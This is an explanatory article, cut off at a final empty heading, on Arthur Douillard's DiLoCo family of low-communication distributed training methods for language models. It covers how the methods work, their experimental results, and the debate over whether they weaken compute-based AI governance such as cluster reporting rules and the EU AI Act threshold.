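# Arthur Douillard's DiLoCo distributed training and its implications for AI governance

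## Arthur Douillard's career and the background to distributed training

Arthur Douillard is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. He was the lead author, with eight co-authors, of the November 2023 paper that introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). DiLoCo trains a single language model on several groups of chips that exchange data only once every few hundred training steps, so the groups can be in different cities or on different continents. Standard training needs thousands of chips in one place, and some proposals for government oversight of AI rely on this, so the paper matters to people who work on AI policy.

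### From continual learning to DiLoCo

Douillard received his doctorate from Sorbonne University in Paris in 2022 with the thesis *Continual Learning for Computer Vision*, according to his profile page at ISIR, a Sorbonne laboratory. His papers from his doctoral years also list an affiliation with Heuritech, a Paris company. By November 2022 he had moved to DeepMind.

In continual learning, training data arrive in stages and their distribution drifts over time, whereas most machine learning assumes a fixed dataset that the model can revisit in any order. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network abruptly and completely loses old knowledge when it learns something new. A network that learns to recognise cats and dogs, and then trains only on cars and buses, will usually stop recognising cats. Retraining on all the data at once would solve the problem, but privacy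 rules, storage limits or limited computing power can make that impossible. Researchers therefore look for a compromise between rigidity (retaining old knowledge) and plasticity (learning new things), and most of Douillard's early papers propose one.

In *PODNet*, Douillard, Cord and colleagues (2020) studied forgetting over long sequences of small tasks, with as many as 50 tasks on a dataset of 100 image classes. They penalised the new model when its internal outputs, summed along the width or height of the image, moved away from the old model's, and they represented each class by several reference vectors instead of one.

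*PLOP* (Douillard, Chen and colleagues, 2020) addresses forgetting in semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. Forgetting has an extra cause in this task because the labels at each stage cover only the new classes. If the model learned the class "person" at an earlier stage, for example, people are now labelled "background". *PLOP* applies the PODNet penalty to small regions of the image as well as to the whole, and uses the old model's confident predictions to fill in the missing labels.

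*DyTox* (Douillard, Ramé and colleagues, 2021) instead changed the architecture, sharing one transformer, the network design behind modern language models, among all tasks. Each new task added only a small classifier and a learned vector of 384 numbers to a model of about 11 million parameters.

*CoMFormer* (Cermelli, Cord and Douillard, 2022) was the first continual learning method to handle both semantic segmentation and panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects of the same class. It predicts whole masks instead of labelling pixels one by one, and its penalty against forgetting is strongest where the old model had found an object.

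The remaining project, *Continuum* (Douillard and Lesort, 2021), is an open-source library of ready-made data loaders and metrics for continual learning. Douillard and Lesort released it because small errors in home-made loaders, such as a wrong data order or a bad test set, can distort an experiment's results.

At DeepMind he first continued to work on continual learning. His entry in the dblp computer-science bibliography, *Arthur Douillard*, includes a benchmark of 100 vision tasks from November 2022. Four of his co-authors on it (Qixuan Feng, Andrei Rusu, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Jiajun Shen) also co-wrote the DiLoCo paper a year later. The bibliography then lists six more papers on DiLoCo and related methods between January 2024 and September 2025. Continual learning and distributed training are related because a network that trains for a while on one slice of the data drifts away from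 what the other slices require. This is a problem both for a model that learns in stages and for copies of a model that learn in separate places.

Douillard also co-authored two papers on other subjects. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages model weights at three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model towards answers people prefer. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation and proposes ways to reduce the harm that persuasive AI systems can do.

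### Why standard training stays on one site

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters, which can be written together as θ. Training improves θ in small steps. At each step the computer draws a batch of text, measures the loss (how badly the model predicts each next piece of text) and computes the gradient g. The gradient has one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. The computer then moves all the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

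θ ← θ − ηg

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Because each batch is a random sample of the data, researchers call this procedure stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Language model developers mostly use a refinement, AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter using earlier gradients but still requires a new gradient at every step.

A single chip is far too slow for a large model, so developers share out the work. The standard way is data parallelism. There are k workers, each a group of well-connected chips that holds a full copy of the model. Every worker draws its own batch and computes its own gradient. The workers then average their k gradients, and each applies the same average to its own copy:

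θ ← θ − η(g₁ + … + gₖ)/k

Since all copies start out equal and receive the same update, they stay equal. The result matches what one very large machine would produce with a batch k times the size. This exactness is the main advantage of data parallelism, but it also makes the method demanding, because each new gradient has to be computed from the updated parameters. No worker can properly begin the next step until the average has arrived.

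A model with 10 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per number, has a gradient of 20 gigabytes (160 gigabits), and the workers must exchange that much data at every step. This would take 160 seconds over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, or 16 seconds at 10 gigabits per second.

In standard training, workers exchange gradients every few hundred milliseconds, according to *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). If the computation for one step takes 0.3 seconds and the exchange takes 16, the chips work for less than 2% of the time. To complete the exchange in 0.3 seconds, each worker would need a connection of more than 500 gigabits per second. This is an underestimate, because the usual averaging procedures make each worker send nearly twice the size of its gradient. Engineers can recover some of the time by compressing the gradients, or by sending those of some layers while the chips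 still compute the others, but the gap between computation time and exchange time is large.

Distance also adds a delay that extra bandwidth cannot remove. Light in glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between two sites 5,000 kilometres apart takes at least 50 milliseconds. For a model of this size, though, bandwidth is the much bigger obstacle.

Short, high-bandwidth cables make the exchange feasible inside a data centre. The need for such fast connections ties training to one site, or at least to sites with very expensive links between them. Douillard and colleagues give other drawbacks of this arrangement as their reasons for wanting an alternative. Several thousand chips need power in the same place. The more chips take part in each synchronised step, the more likely it is that one will fail and halt the run. The method also uses mixed hardware poorly,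 since fast chips have to wait for slow ones. Several smaller clusters might be easier to find than one big one, but there would have to be a way for them to train a model together.

### Local SGD, Federated Averaging and FedOpt

Local SGD reduces traffic by having workers exchange data less often. All workers start from the same parameters θ, and each takes H steps on its own data without contacting the others. They then average their parameters and start the next round from that average. With H = 1, the average of θ − ηg₁, θ − ηg₂ and so on is exactly the data-parallel update above. With H = 20, the traffic falls by a factor of 20. In the 10-billion-parameter example, the workers would exchange 20 gigabytes every 20 steps, or 1 gigabyte per step on average.

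When workers take H steps between averages, training is no longer equivalent to training on one large machine. After the first step the workers hold different parameters, so they compute their later gradients at different points, and averaging their parameters is not guaranteed to produce a good model. How far they drift apart depends on H, the learning rate and how much their data differ. Researchers have repeatedly found that they can average neural networks with a common starting point without much damage. This empirical regularity, which the literature calls linear mode connectivity, could easily have failed to hold, because a neural network's loss is not a simple bowl with one lowest point.

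The earliest instance of local SGD that Douillard and colleagues know of was designed for phones rather than data centres. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) wanted to train models on the text and photos on people's phones, which were too private or too bulky to collect centrally. In their approach, called federated learning, the data stay on each phone, which shares only its changes to the model. Their algorithm, Federated Averaging or FedAvg, has each phone train locally for a while and then averages the results into a shared model. Across five model architectures and four datasets, it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than SGD with an exchange at every step.

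The experiments also covered a difficulty that data centres can usually avoid, which is that both the content and the amount of data vary from phone to phone. FedAvg handled both kinds of variation. This result matters for any later scheme in which distant sites train on different data.

Other researchers studied local SGD for different reasons. Sebastian Stich (2019) examined it as a way to limit communication in ordinary distributed training, which is the purpose closest to DiLoCo's. Tao Lin and colleagues (2020) used it to help models trained with large batches generalise better.

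FedAvg had a weakness of its own. It was often hard to tune and could converge badly, as Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, point out. Their answer, which later papers call FedOpt, changes what happens at the moment of merging. Let θ be the shared model at the start of a round and θ₁, …, θₖ the workers' parameters at the end of it. The average change, with its sign reversed, is

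Δ = θ − (θ₁ + … + θₖ)/k

FedAvg subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the workers' parameters. FedOpt treats Δ as a gradient and passes it to a second optimiser. Each worker updates its own copy of the model in inner steps, and an outer step then merges the changes into the shared model, using Δ as the outer gradient.

Unlike plain averaging, an outer optimiser can keep a record of changes from earlier rounds and use it to choose the size and direction of the next one. Reddi and colleagues built versions with three adaptive optimisers (Adagrad, Adam and Yogi), analysed their convergence when participants hold different kinds of data, and found in extensive experiments that they significantly improved federated learning.

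By 2023, the main parts of DiLoCo already existed. Even its outer optimiser, Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each earlier update into the next, had appeared in a federated method called FedMom. But nobody had shown that the approach would work for large language models with long gaps between exchanges. FedMom's language model was a small recurrent network trained on two workers, with an exchange every 20 steps. Most related work also kept H at 20 or below, which meant exchanges were too frequent for many poorly connected sites. In larger tests, Ortiz and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and concluded that local SGD had problems at scale. Quality fell with 16 or more workers, even at intervals as short as 8 steps. DiLoCo keeps FedOpt's two levels but lengthens the interval to about 500 steps.

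### Where training happens and who can oversee it

Methods of this family, called low-communication training, can serve different kinds of users. In distributed training, one developer usually controls all the sites and joins them to train a single model. In decentralised training, many independent contributors supply the hardware, usually over the internet. Douillard and colleagues write mainly about joining several computing clusters, but they also mention collaborative systems such as Petals, in which users lend their own devices and the number of available chips changes as people join and leave. The difference matters for regulation because a company with five data centres is much easier to find than a thousand volunteers.

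Compute governance means overseeing AI development by tracking or controlling the chips and clusters it needs, for example through export controls on advanced chips or reporting rules for large data centres. It rests on the assumption that developers train the largest models in a few large, densely connected clusters, which governments can locate and inspect.

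## How DiLoCo and its successors work

DiLoCo uses AdamW for the inner steps and Nesterov momentum for the outer ones. Douillard and colleagues begin with a shared model whose parameters θ can be random or already partly trained. They split the training data into k shards, one per worker, and train in rounds:

1. Each worker i copies the shared model, so θᵢ = θ.
2. Each worker takes H inner steps with AdamW on its own shard.
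3. The workers average their changes to get the outer gradient Δ, as in FedOpt.
4. An outer step with Nesterov momentum updates the shared model, and the next round begins:

   v ← μv + Δ
   θ ← θ − λ(Δ + μv)

Here v is a running record of past outer gradients, μ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the record fades, and λ is the outer learning rate. After T rounds, a worker has taken T × H inner steps but has exchanged data only T times. The chips within a worker can still use ordinary data parallelism over fast local cables.

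To see what the momentum does, suppose a single parameter has a shared value of 1.00 and two workers finish the round at 0.90 and 0.94. The outer gradient is 0.08, and plain averaging would give 0.92. With μ = 0.9 and λ = 0.7, the first outer step instead moves the value by 0.106, to about 0.894. If the workers move by another 0.08 on average in the next round, the outer step is 0.152, nearly twice their average change. Momentum therefore amplifies changes that persist from round to round and partly cancels those that keep reversing.

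Two older methods are special cases of DiLoCo. With plain SGD at a learning rate of 1 as the outer optimiser, DiLoCo is Federated Averaging. If there is also only one round, the workers train separately to the end and average their weights once, which is known as model souping. The choice of outer optimiser matters a good deal. Douillard and colleagues tuned several, and both plain SGD and Adam performed poorly, with Adam particularly unstable.

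### The 2023 experiments

The main experiment trained a transformer with 150 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on C4, a public collection of web text. Douillard and colleagues first trained the model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. Eight workers then continued training it for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps, or 64,000 steps each. To make the task harder, the researchers grouped the text by similarity and gave each worker a different group.

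The table compares DiLoCo with three other ways of continuing to train the same starting model. It measures time in training steps and excludes the time spent exchanging data.

| Training run | Exchange between workers | Time | Compute and data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, standard batch | None | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Synchronous data parallelism, 8× batch | Every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
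| DiLoCo, 8 workers | Every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One worker, 8× as many steps | None | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

With equal compute and time, DiLoCo did slightly better than synchronous training while making 500 times fewer exchanges. The long run did better still on the same amount of data, so doing the work in parallel worsens the result. Here, that loss was smaller with DiLoCo than with a very large batch.

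The most important follow-up test varied H, the number of local training steps between exchanges, from 50 to 2,000. More frequent exchanges gave better models, but the gains below H = 500 were small. At H = 1,000, perplexity was only 2.9% higher than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the traffic. Douillard and colleagues chose H = 500 as a compromise.

Skipping the initial phase of ordinary training and starting DiLoCo from random parameters raised perplexity by only about 0.1. Perplexity also barely changed when workers received similar data (15.08) instead of different data (15.02). Adding workers helped up to a point. Perplexity fell from 15.02 with 8 workers to 14.91 with 16, but was 14.96 with 64 workers, even though they used eight times the compute of 8.

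### Unequal workers and models too large for one site

In the original method, every worker has to finish its H steps before the outer step, so a fast cluster waits for a slow one. *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (Liu et al., 2024) removes the wait by letting each worker send its outer gradient as soon as it is ready. The gradient updates the shared model immediately, and the worker continues from the newest version.

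The simple asynchronous version trained worse per step than the synchronous method. A slow worker's outer gradient is stale, because the worker computed it from an older version of the shared model, and momentum carries the stale change into later updates. To correct this, Liu and colleagues updated the momentum only after several outer gradients had arrived, and gave slower workers fewer inner steps so that all workers would finish at about the same time. On models of up to 150 million parameters, the corrected method matched synchronous training in perplexity per update and took much less time.

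Memory is another limit. Each DiLoCo worker holds the whole model, so a larger model needs larger sites. Douillard and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with DiPaCo (Distributed Path Composition), which divides a model into modules and trains paths through them. Two levels with 16 modules each, for instance, give 16 × 16 = 256 possible paths. A router assigns each whole document to one path before training on it, so a worker needs only the modules on its own path. Most mixture-of-experts models also activate only part of the network at a time, but they choose experts for each word or word fragment. Workers whose paths share a module use DiLoCo to merge their changes to it.

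DiPaCo, with 256 paths of 150 million parameters each, outperformed an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters in the same number of training steps and less time. Each path could train on a separate island. The finished system runs only one path for a given text, so nobody has to assemble all the modules in one place to use it. However, DiPaCo departs much further from normal practice than DiLoCo because it changes the model as well as the training procedure. The later methods in this line returned to ordinary models and focused on network communication.

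### Spreading out the traffic

The 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier example exchanges 20 gigabytes per merge. With H = 500, the average falls to 40 megabytes per step, but the whole 20 gigabytes still moves at once at the end of each round. If a step takes 0.3 seconds, 500 steps take 150 seconds. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, the exchange then takes another 160 seconds, leaving the chips idle for slightly more than half the time. At 10 gigabits per second, the exchange takes 16 seconds, and the chips are idle for about a tenth of the time.

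*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) makes three changes to deal with this burst. The first divides the model into fragments of several layers each and synchronises them at staggered times. With H = 100 and two fragments, one fragment synchronises at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still trains for H steps between synchronisations, and total traffic stays the same, but peak traffic is now proportional to the size of a fragment rather than the whole model.

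The second change is to let workers continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged outer gradient arrives τ steps later, the worker applies the outer step to the old shared fragment and then mixes the result with its own newer version:

new fragment = α × (local version) + (1 − α) × (merged version)

With α = 0, the worker discards the progress it made on that fragment during the wait, and with α = 1, it ignores the other workers' updates. An even mix (α = 0.5) worked well with two workers and long delays. In later experiments with more workers, α = 0 worked better, probably because the merged version then contains more information than any single worker's.

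The third change is that workers compress the outer gradient, sending each number with 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent. These bits can represent only positive and negative powers of two, a very coarse scale, but the researchers found no loss of quality, even for models with billions of parameters. Workers keep the inner gradients, and the sums of the outer gradients they receive, at full precision.

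The three changes make a slow link usable in the 20-gigabyte example. Each of twenty equal fragments would take up 1 gigabyte at 2 bytes per number, or 250 megabytes at 4 bits. Each worker would send one fragment every 25 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and the transfer would take about 2 seconds over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection while the chips kept working. Averaging among many workers can nearly double the amount of data sent, but the transfer would still finish before the next fragment was due.

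The researchers' own simulations gave similar results. To keep chips computing 95% of the time, Streaming DiLoCo needed roughly 1 to 5 gigabits per second for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, while data parallelism needed about 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second respectively. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement hardly grows with model size because computation per step grows faster than the data to exchange, which leaves more time to send each fragment. The simulations covered only the links between data centres. In real training runs with two workers and models of up to 4 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo produced models of similar quality to those trained with data parallelism.

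DiLoCo also needs about two-thirds more memory than data parallelism, because each worker stores the last shared model and the outer momentum along with the usual parameters and AdamW's records. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of the extra data in cheaper memory outside the chips and fetch a fragment only when it is due. The researchers estimate that a 100-billion-parameter model would then need about 2% more memory on the chips themselves.

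On 19 August 2026, Google announced that MaxText, its open-source library for training language models, now supports Streaming DiLoCo, including over low-bandwidth links between sites. Anyone who uses the library can therefore try the method without writing the code for it. Google did not say in the announcement whether it trains its own flagship models this way.

A few steps of overlap may still be too short on a very slow link. Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025), in *Eager Updates for Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, stretched the overlap to a whole round. Simply using every outer gradient one round late makes training worse. But a worker has its own latest outer gradient immediately and has to wait only for the others', so it can combine the two:

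Δ used by worker i = (its own latest outer gradient + the others' from the previous round)/k

This "eager" version performed about as well as standard DiLoCo where bandwidth was low. In the running example, an exchange could take the full 150 seconds of a round without stopping the chips. The workers no longer start each round from identical parameters, because each has used a slightly different mixture.

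### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo and eager updates save bandwidth, but every worker still has to take part in each merge. If one breaks down, the rest eventually stop. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) puts a central synchroniser between the workers. The synchroniser holds the shared model and runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Workers train continuously and report their progress, and the synchroniser collects one fragment of the model at a time from whichever workers are available. In the main experiments it needed only one worker to proceed, but it waited briefly for others when the network had time to spare. A worker that has been away for a long time copies the current state from a healthy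 worker and rejoins.

Workers that have done different amounts of work should not count equally in the merge. The synchroniser gives each one the weight

tokens × (tokens/steps)

where tokens are the small pieces of text (or image) that the worker has processed since its last update. A worker running at half speed gets half the weight of a healthy one. A worker that has lost half its chips, and so takes the same number of steps on half as much data, gets a quarter.

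The team also changed how it merged the workers' outer gradients. These gradients are almost perpendicular to one another, so averaging eight of equal length gives a result only about 35% as long. For most of the model, the team averaged length and direction separately, which reduced the need to retune the outer optimiser whenever the number of workers changed.

One of the most prominent figures for Decoupled DiLoCo, its bandwidth requirement, comes from a simulation. The simulation assumed a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres, with one second of computation per step. Decoupled DiLoCo would need 0.84 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while data parallelism would need 198. The Decoupled DiLoCo figure assumes 4-bit exchange, and rises to 3.3 at 16 bits. There seems to be little room for more compression of this simple kind, since in a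 test on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09% but 2 bits raised it by 32%.

The other simulated figure is goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares 88% with 27% for data parallelism under heavy failures. That is a weak baseline, because it assumes that data parallelism stops completely whenever a chip fails. Google already has "elastic" systems that drop the affected group of chips and continue after a short pause. The research paper includes both versions, with one failure per chip per year:

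| Goodput in simulation | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 workers | 98% | 88% | 80% |

The advantage over the elastic system is still large at 1.2 million chips (88% to 58%) but smaller at 150,000 (98% to 88%). The team chose the chip counts arbitrarily, so the table is better evidence of how the methods compare as clusters grow than of what any particular cluster would achieve.

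The evidence on model quality comes from real training runs. Douillard reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for data parallelism, using versions of Google's Gemma 4 models. In the paper's most demanding comparison, the team trained 5-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens and imitated the failures of a 1.2-million-chip system by removing parts of the computation. Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8% on text tasks and 58.6% on image tasks, compared with 69.7% and 59.4% for elastic data parallelism under the same failures. The largest models compared for quality had 9 billion parameters, and the methods again scored within about a point of each other.

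Other real runs tested uneven hardware by mixing two generations of Google's TPU chips. Waiting for all eight workers at every merge reduced goodput to 84%. Proceeding with the first to report restored it to 100% but cut the average score on image tasks from 37.6% to 25.7%. Adding the brief wait for others raised the score to 37.0% without reducing goodput. The team also added workers temporarily, as a company might with chips that are idle at night. Raising the number from 4 to 16 for half the computation cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for data parallelism, and left quality about the same.

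In the long-distance run, Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight workers in four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was about as fast as with all eight workers in one data centre, and more than 20 times faster than data parallelism over the same long-distance links. The team calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. They report no benchmark scores for this model; the 64.1% and 64.4% are from the Gemma runs.

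## The main views on what DiLoCo means for AI oversight

Douillard's case for DiLoCo is technical. *The Economist* reported in January 2025 that he expected the approach to become the norm and saw no reason why it would not scale. When they announced Decoupled DiLoCo in April 2026, Douillard and his team acknowledged that tightly synchronised training works very well for today's best models, but they were concerned that keeping every chip in step would become steadily harder in future systems. They also wanted to use idle chips, wherever they are, and to get more years out of older ones.

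DiPaCo, the modular method from 2024, had a more open-ended aim. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted its "long-term dream" in issue 367 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. The dream was a "never-ending, community-driven, modular learning system" from which anyone could assemble new models. Douillard has made no known public statement on regulation, and his technical aims do not commit him to any of the positions below.

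### Jack Clark's argument

Clark discussed the regulatory implications in *Import AI 349* in November 2023, the month the DiLoCo paper appeared. He pointed out that if developers can split a large cluster into several distant ones with almost no loss of quality, watching the largest clusters no longer shows where the largest models come from. He concluded that the more practical distributed training becomes, the harder it is to govern AI with "blunt tools targeted at big blobs of compute".

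However, he thought scepticism was reasonable until someone showed the method working at scale, because the DiLoCo models had 60 to 400 million parameters, while commercial models had tens or hundreds of billions.

His 2024 discussion of DiPaCo added a reason to expect progress, which is that Google wants to train models too large for any one data centre and so has to develop distributed training. The same techniques undermine policy aimed at centralised computing, even if nobody is trying to avoid oversight. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published soon after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, applies this reasoning to nearly the whole field. Large companies face power shortages at individual sites, most universities have a few hundred chips at best, and Chinese developers have to work around US export controls. With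 so many groups wanting distributed training, some progress is very likely, but their demand doesn't show how much progress to expect.

Clark also forecast a distributed training run for a 30-billion-parameter model by April 2025. That month, he reported in *Import AI 409* that the startup Prime Intellect had begun training INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters. The run had 18 contributors across America, Australia and northern Europe. He then forecast a run for a model with 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025.

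That forecast was also correct. In June, *Import AI 418* (Clark, 2025) described DiLoCoX, a modified DiLoCo whose developers reported pre-training a 107-billion-parameter model. By the end of December, Covenant AI was training the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

Parameter counts make distributed training look more advanced than it is, however. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 demonstrated distributed reinforcement learning on an existing model, which requires less communication than training from scratch. Covenant AI did train Covenant-72B from scratch, but Clark, in *ImportAI 449* in March 2026, called the result "a long way from the frontier". The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.7 for a Llama 2 model of similar size that Meta released in 2023. About 20 participants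 supplied eight chips each, or about 160 in total, while developers of the most advanced models use tens or hundreds of thousands.

Over these issues of the newsletter, he shifted from writing about the tools of regulation to writing about who gets to build powerful AI. In April 2025 he imagined loose federations of organisations pooling their chips across the world. A week later, in *Import AI 410*, he took a $50 million investment in the startup Nous Research as a sign that funding might help distributed training reach the scale of proprietary models. By March 2026 he also considered a more modest outcome, in which many models trained this way run on people's own devices while proprietary models still dominate the cloud. None of this contradicts his original claim that oversight gets harder if distributed training catches up, which it has not done so far.

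### One company's sites or many people's chips

Clark uses "distributed training" for both Google's plans and Covenant's volunteers. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) want policymakers to separate the two by whether a central body coordinates the run. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centres, is a distributed model, while INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet on contributors' chips, is decentralised.

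Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training will mainly help the leading companies get round power shortages and stay ahead. A decentralised run may eventually have nobody in charge for a regulator to contact.

Kryś and colleagues consider detectability one of the properties at risk. Regulators often use training compute to identify models that may need attention. Low-communication methods make it more feasible to divide a training run among cloud providers so that none of them sees the whole run. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. They do not know how likely anyone is to attempt it, but they think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to reduce the risk.

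They also worry about "shutdownability", the ability to stop a model's training or use if it proves dangerous. Openly released models already make this harder, but running one at large scale still takes expensive chips, which are usually in data centres where authorities can intervene. Authorities might have no such place to intervene in a true peer-to-peer network, whose members coordinate directly without a central server.

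No training system had reached that stage when they wrote, and Decoupled DiLoCo is far from it, since every merge passes through a synchroniser and one company runs all the sites. But engineers designed it to keep training after the loss of a site, so an authority could not end a run by closing one data centre and would have to act against the company as a whole.

Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether decentralised AI is good or bad overall. It could spread dangerous capabilities to more people. It could also reduce the concentration of power in a few companies, and let people contribute private data to training without handing it over. If decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve, they think governments may not need to intervene.

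Kryś and colleagues also do not think that chips have become less important. DiLoCo does not reduce the arithmetic chips must do, and large companies can adopt any improvement that outsiders invent. They therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful for the foreseeable future.

Others are more pessimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade. It also discusses a more thorough sceptic, Mueller, who holds that AI compute is "just distributed computing". He argues that governing it would require controlling distributed computing in general, which he considers unrealistic at best.

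### The reply from Heim and Pilz

Mueller's argument works best if AI chips are much like other computers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give reasons to doubt that. They identify four properties that make computing power practical to govern:

- **Detectability:** a large AI supercomputer contains tens of thousands of chips and can use as much power as tens of thousands of US households.
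- **Excludability:** whoever holds a chip can refuse others the use of it, which is much harder with data or a published algorithm.
- **Quantifiability:** officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- **Supply chain concentration:** a small number of companies dominate key steps in making advanced chips.

DiLoCo mainly affects detectability. Sastry and colleagues anticipated this when they noted that training spread over many data centres, or on lower-quality hardware, might undermine detectability if it became more viable. Someone still manufactures and sells the chips in a small data centre, and someone can still switch them off. But DiLoCo weakens one mechanism on Sastry and colleagues' list, capping computing clusters by physically limiting the connections between chips, because slow connections between clusters are now much less of an obstacle.

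Lennart Heim, a lead author of that paper, and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that the worry is overstated. Only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even across several locations. A government can track those companies' chip purchases however widely they spread the chips. Cloud providers already collect data on customers' usage and network traffic, and a government programme could have them share it. Anyone building in secret would have to hide the sites, each still large, and the construction of fibre-optic links between them.

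The point about the size of sites is convincing for the largest runs. Experts cited by Transformer predict that a frontier training run will need 5 gigawatts by 2030. Splitting that run across 50 sites would still require 100 megawatts per site, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of roughly that size existed in 2023. Splitting a run this large therefore increases the number of sites to watch, but each one is still conspicuous.

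The point about fibre is now weaker. Douillard's team describes the bandwidth it used between four US regions as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centres. If much larger models can be trained over similar links, as the Streaming DiLoCo simulations suggest, new cable routes will be a poor warning sign. Cloud records are also limited, because they reveal a divided run only if providers compare them, and the sharing programme Heim and Pilz describe was only a suggestion.

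Transformer cautions that large sites and heavy fibre links may matter less if reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of development. In this kind of training, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Chips need to exchange updates less often, so companies could spread the training out more easily. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, stressed in the article that nobody understood this well. INTELLECT-2 shows that reinforcement learning across continents is possible. But Kryś and colleagues note that the finished model seems to perform worse than the one it started from, and that it is unclear whether decentralisation was the cause.

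The reply is also incomplete because it concerns only frontier models. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists two conditions for rules based on training compute to work: advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Monitoring a dozen companies helps with the first condition but not the second. If developers learn to get dangerous capabilities out of less compute, more organisations will be able to produce them, and DiLoCo would let some of these organisations combine clusters that are too small individually.

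### How actual rules treat a divided run

DiLoCo's effect on a rule depends on what the rule measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had two separate triggers for reporting to the US government, and the EU's AI Act has a third.

| Rule | What it counts | Training across distant sites |
|---|---|---|
| US order, clusters | Machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second | Each site counts separately |
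| US order, models | Over 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ if the data are mainly biological sequences | The total counts |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP in training | The total counts |

The cluster definition almost perfectly fits Clark's description of policy aimed at big blobs of compute. A capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 16-bit precision. A company with 50,000 of them at each of four distant sites would have had twice that capacity but no reportable cluster. It would still have had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

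The gap came from the order's wording. Sastry and colleagues define a cluster as any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. A rule with that definition would have covered all four sites together. In any case, President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The EU threshold does not have this gap, because it applies wherever the chips were. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the provider must then notify the European Commission. DiLoCo could change the Commission's chance of noticing a provider that fails to do so. Decentralised training also raises the question of who the provider is when hundreds of strangers have trained a model together.

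That question is not yet urgent for the largest decentralised models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the EU threshold.

Hyperdimensional objects to compute thresholds for reasons that do not depend on distributed training. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers. If legislators raise the threshold, they miss smaller models that have caught up with older large ones. The essay gives the example of GPT-4, which models with 8 billion parameters matched on key benchmarks within 18 months. Distributed training adds a further difficulty for rules that require data centres to identify their large customers, as SB 1047 would have done, because an operator can recognise a large run only if enough of it takes place in its data centre.

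Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could use distributed hardware to escape monitoring, and calls for countermeasures that include chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and memory and compute thresholds for clusters. *The Closing Window* also considers limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, but warns that if this is not enough, lowering the permitted size of those clusters would make tracking more difficult and more intrusive.

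### Where the disagreement lies

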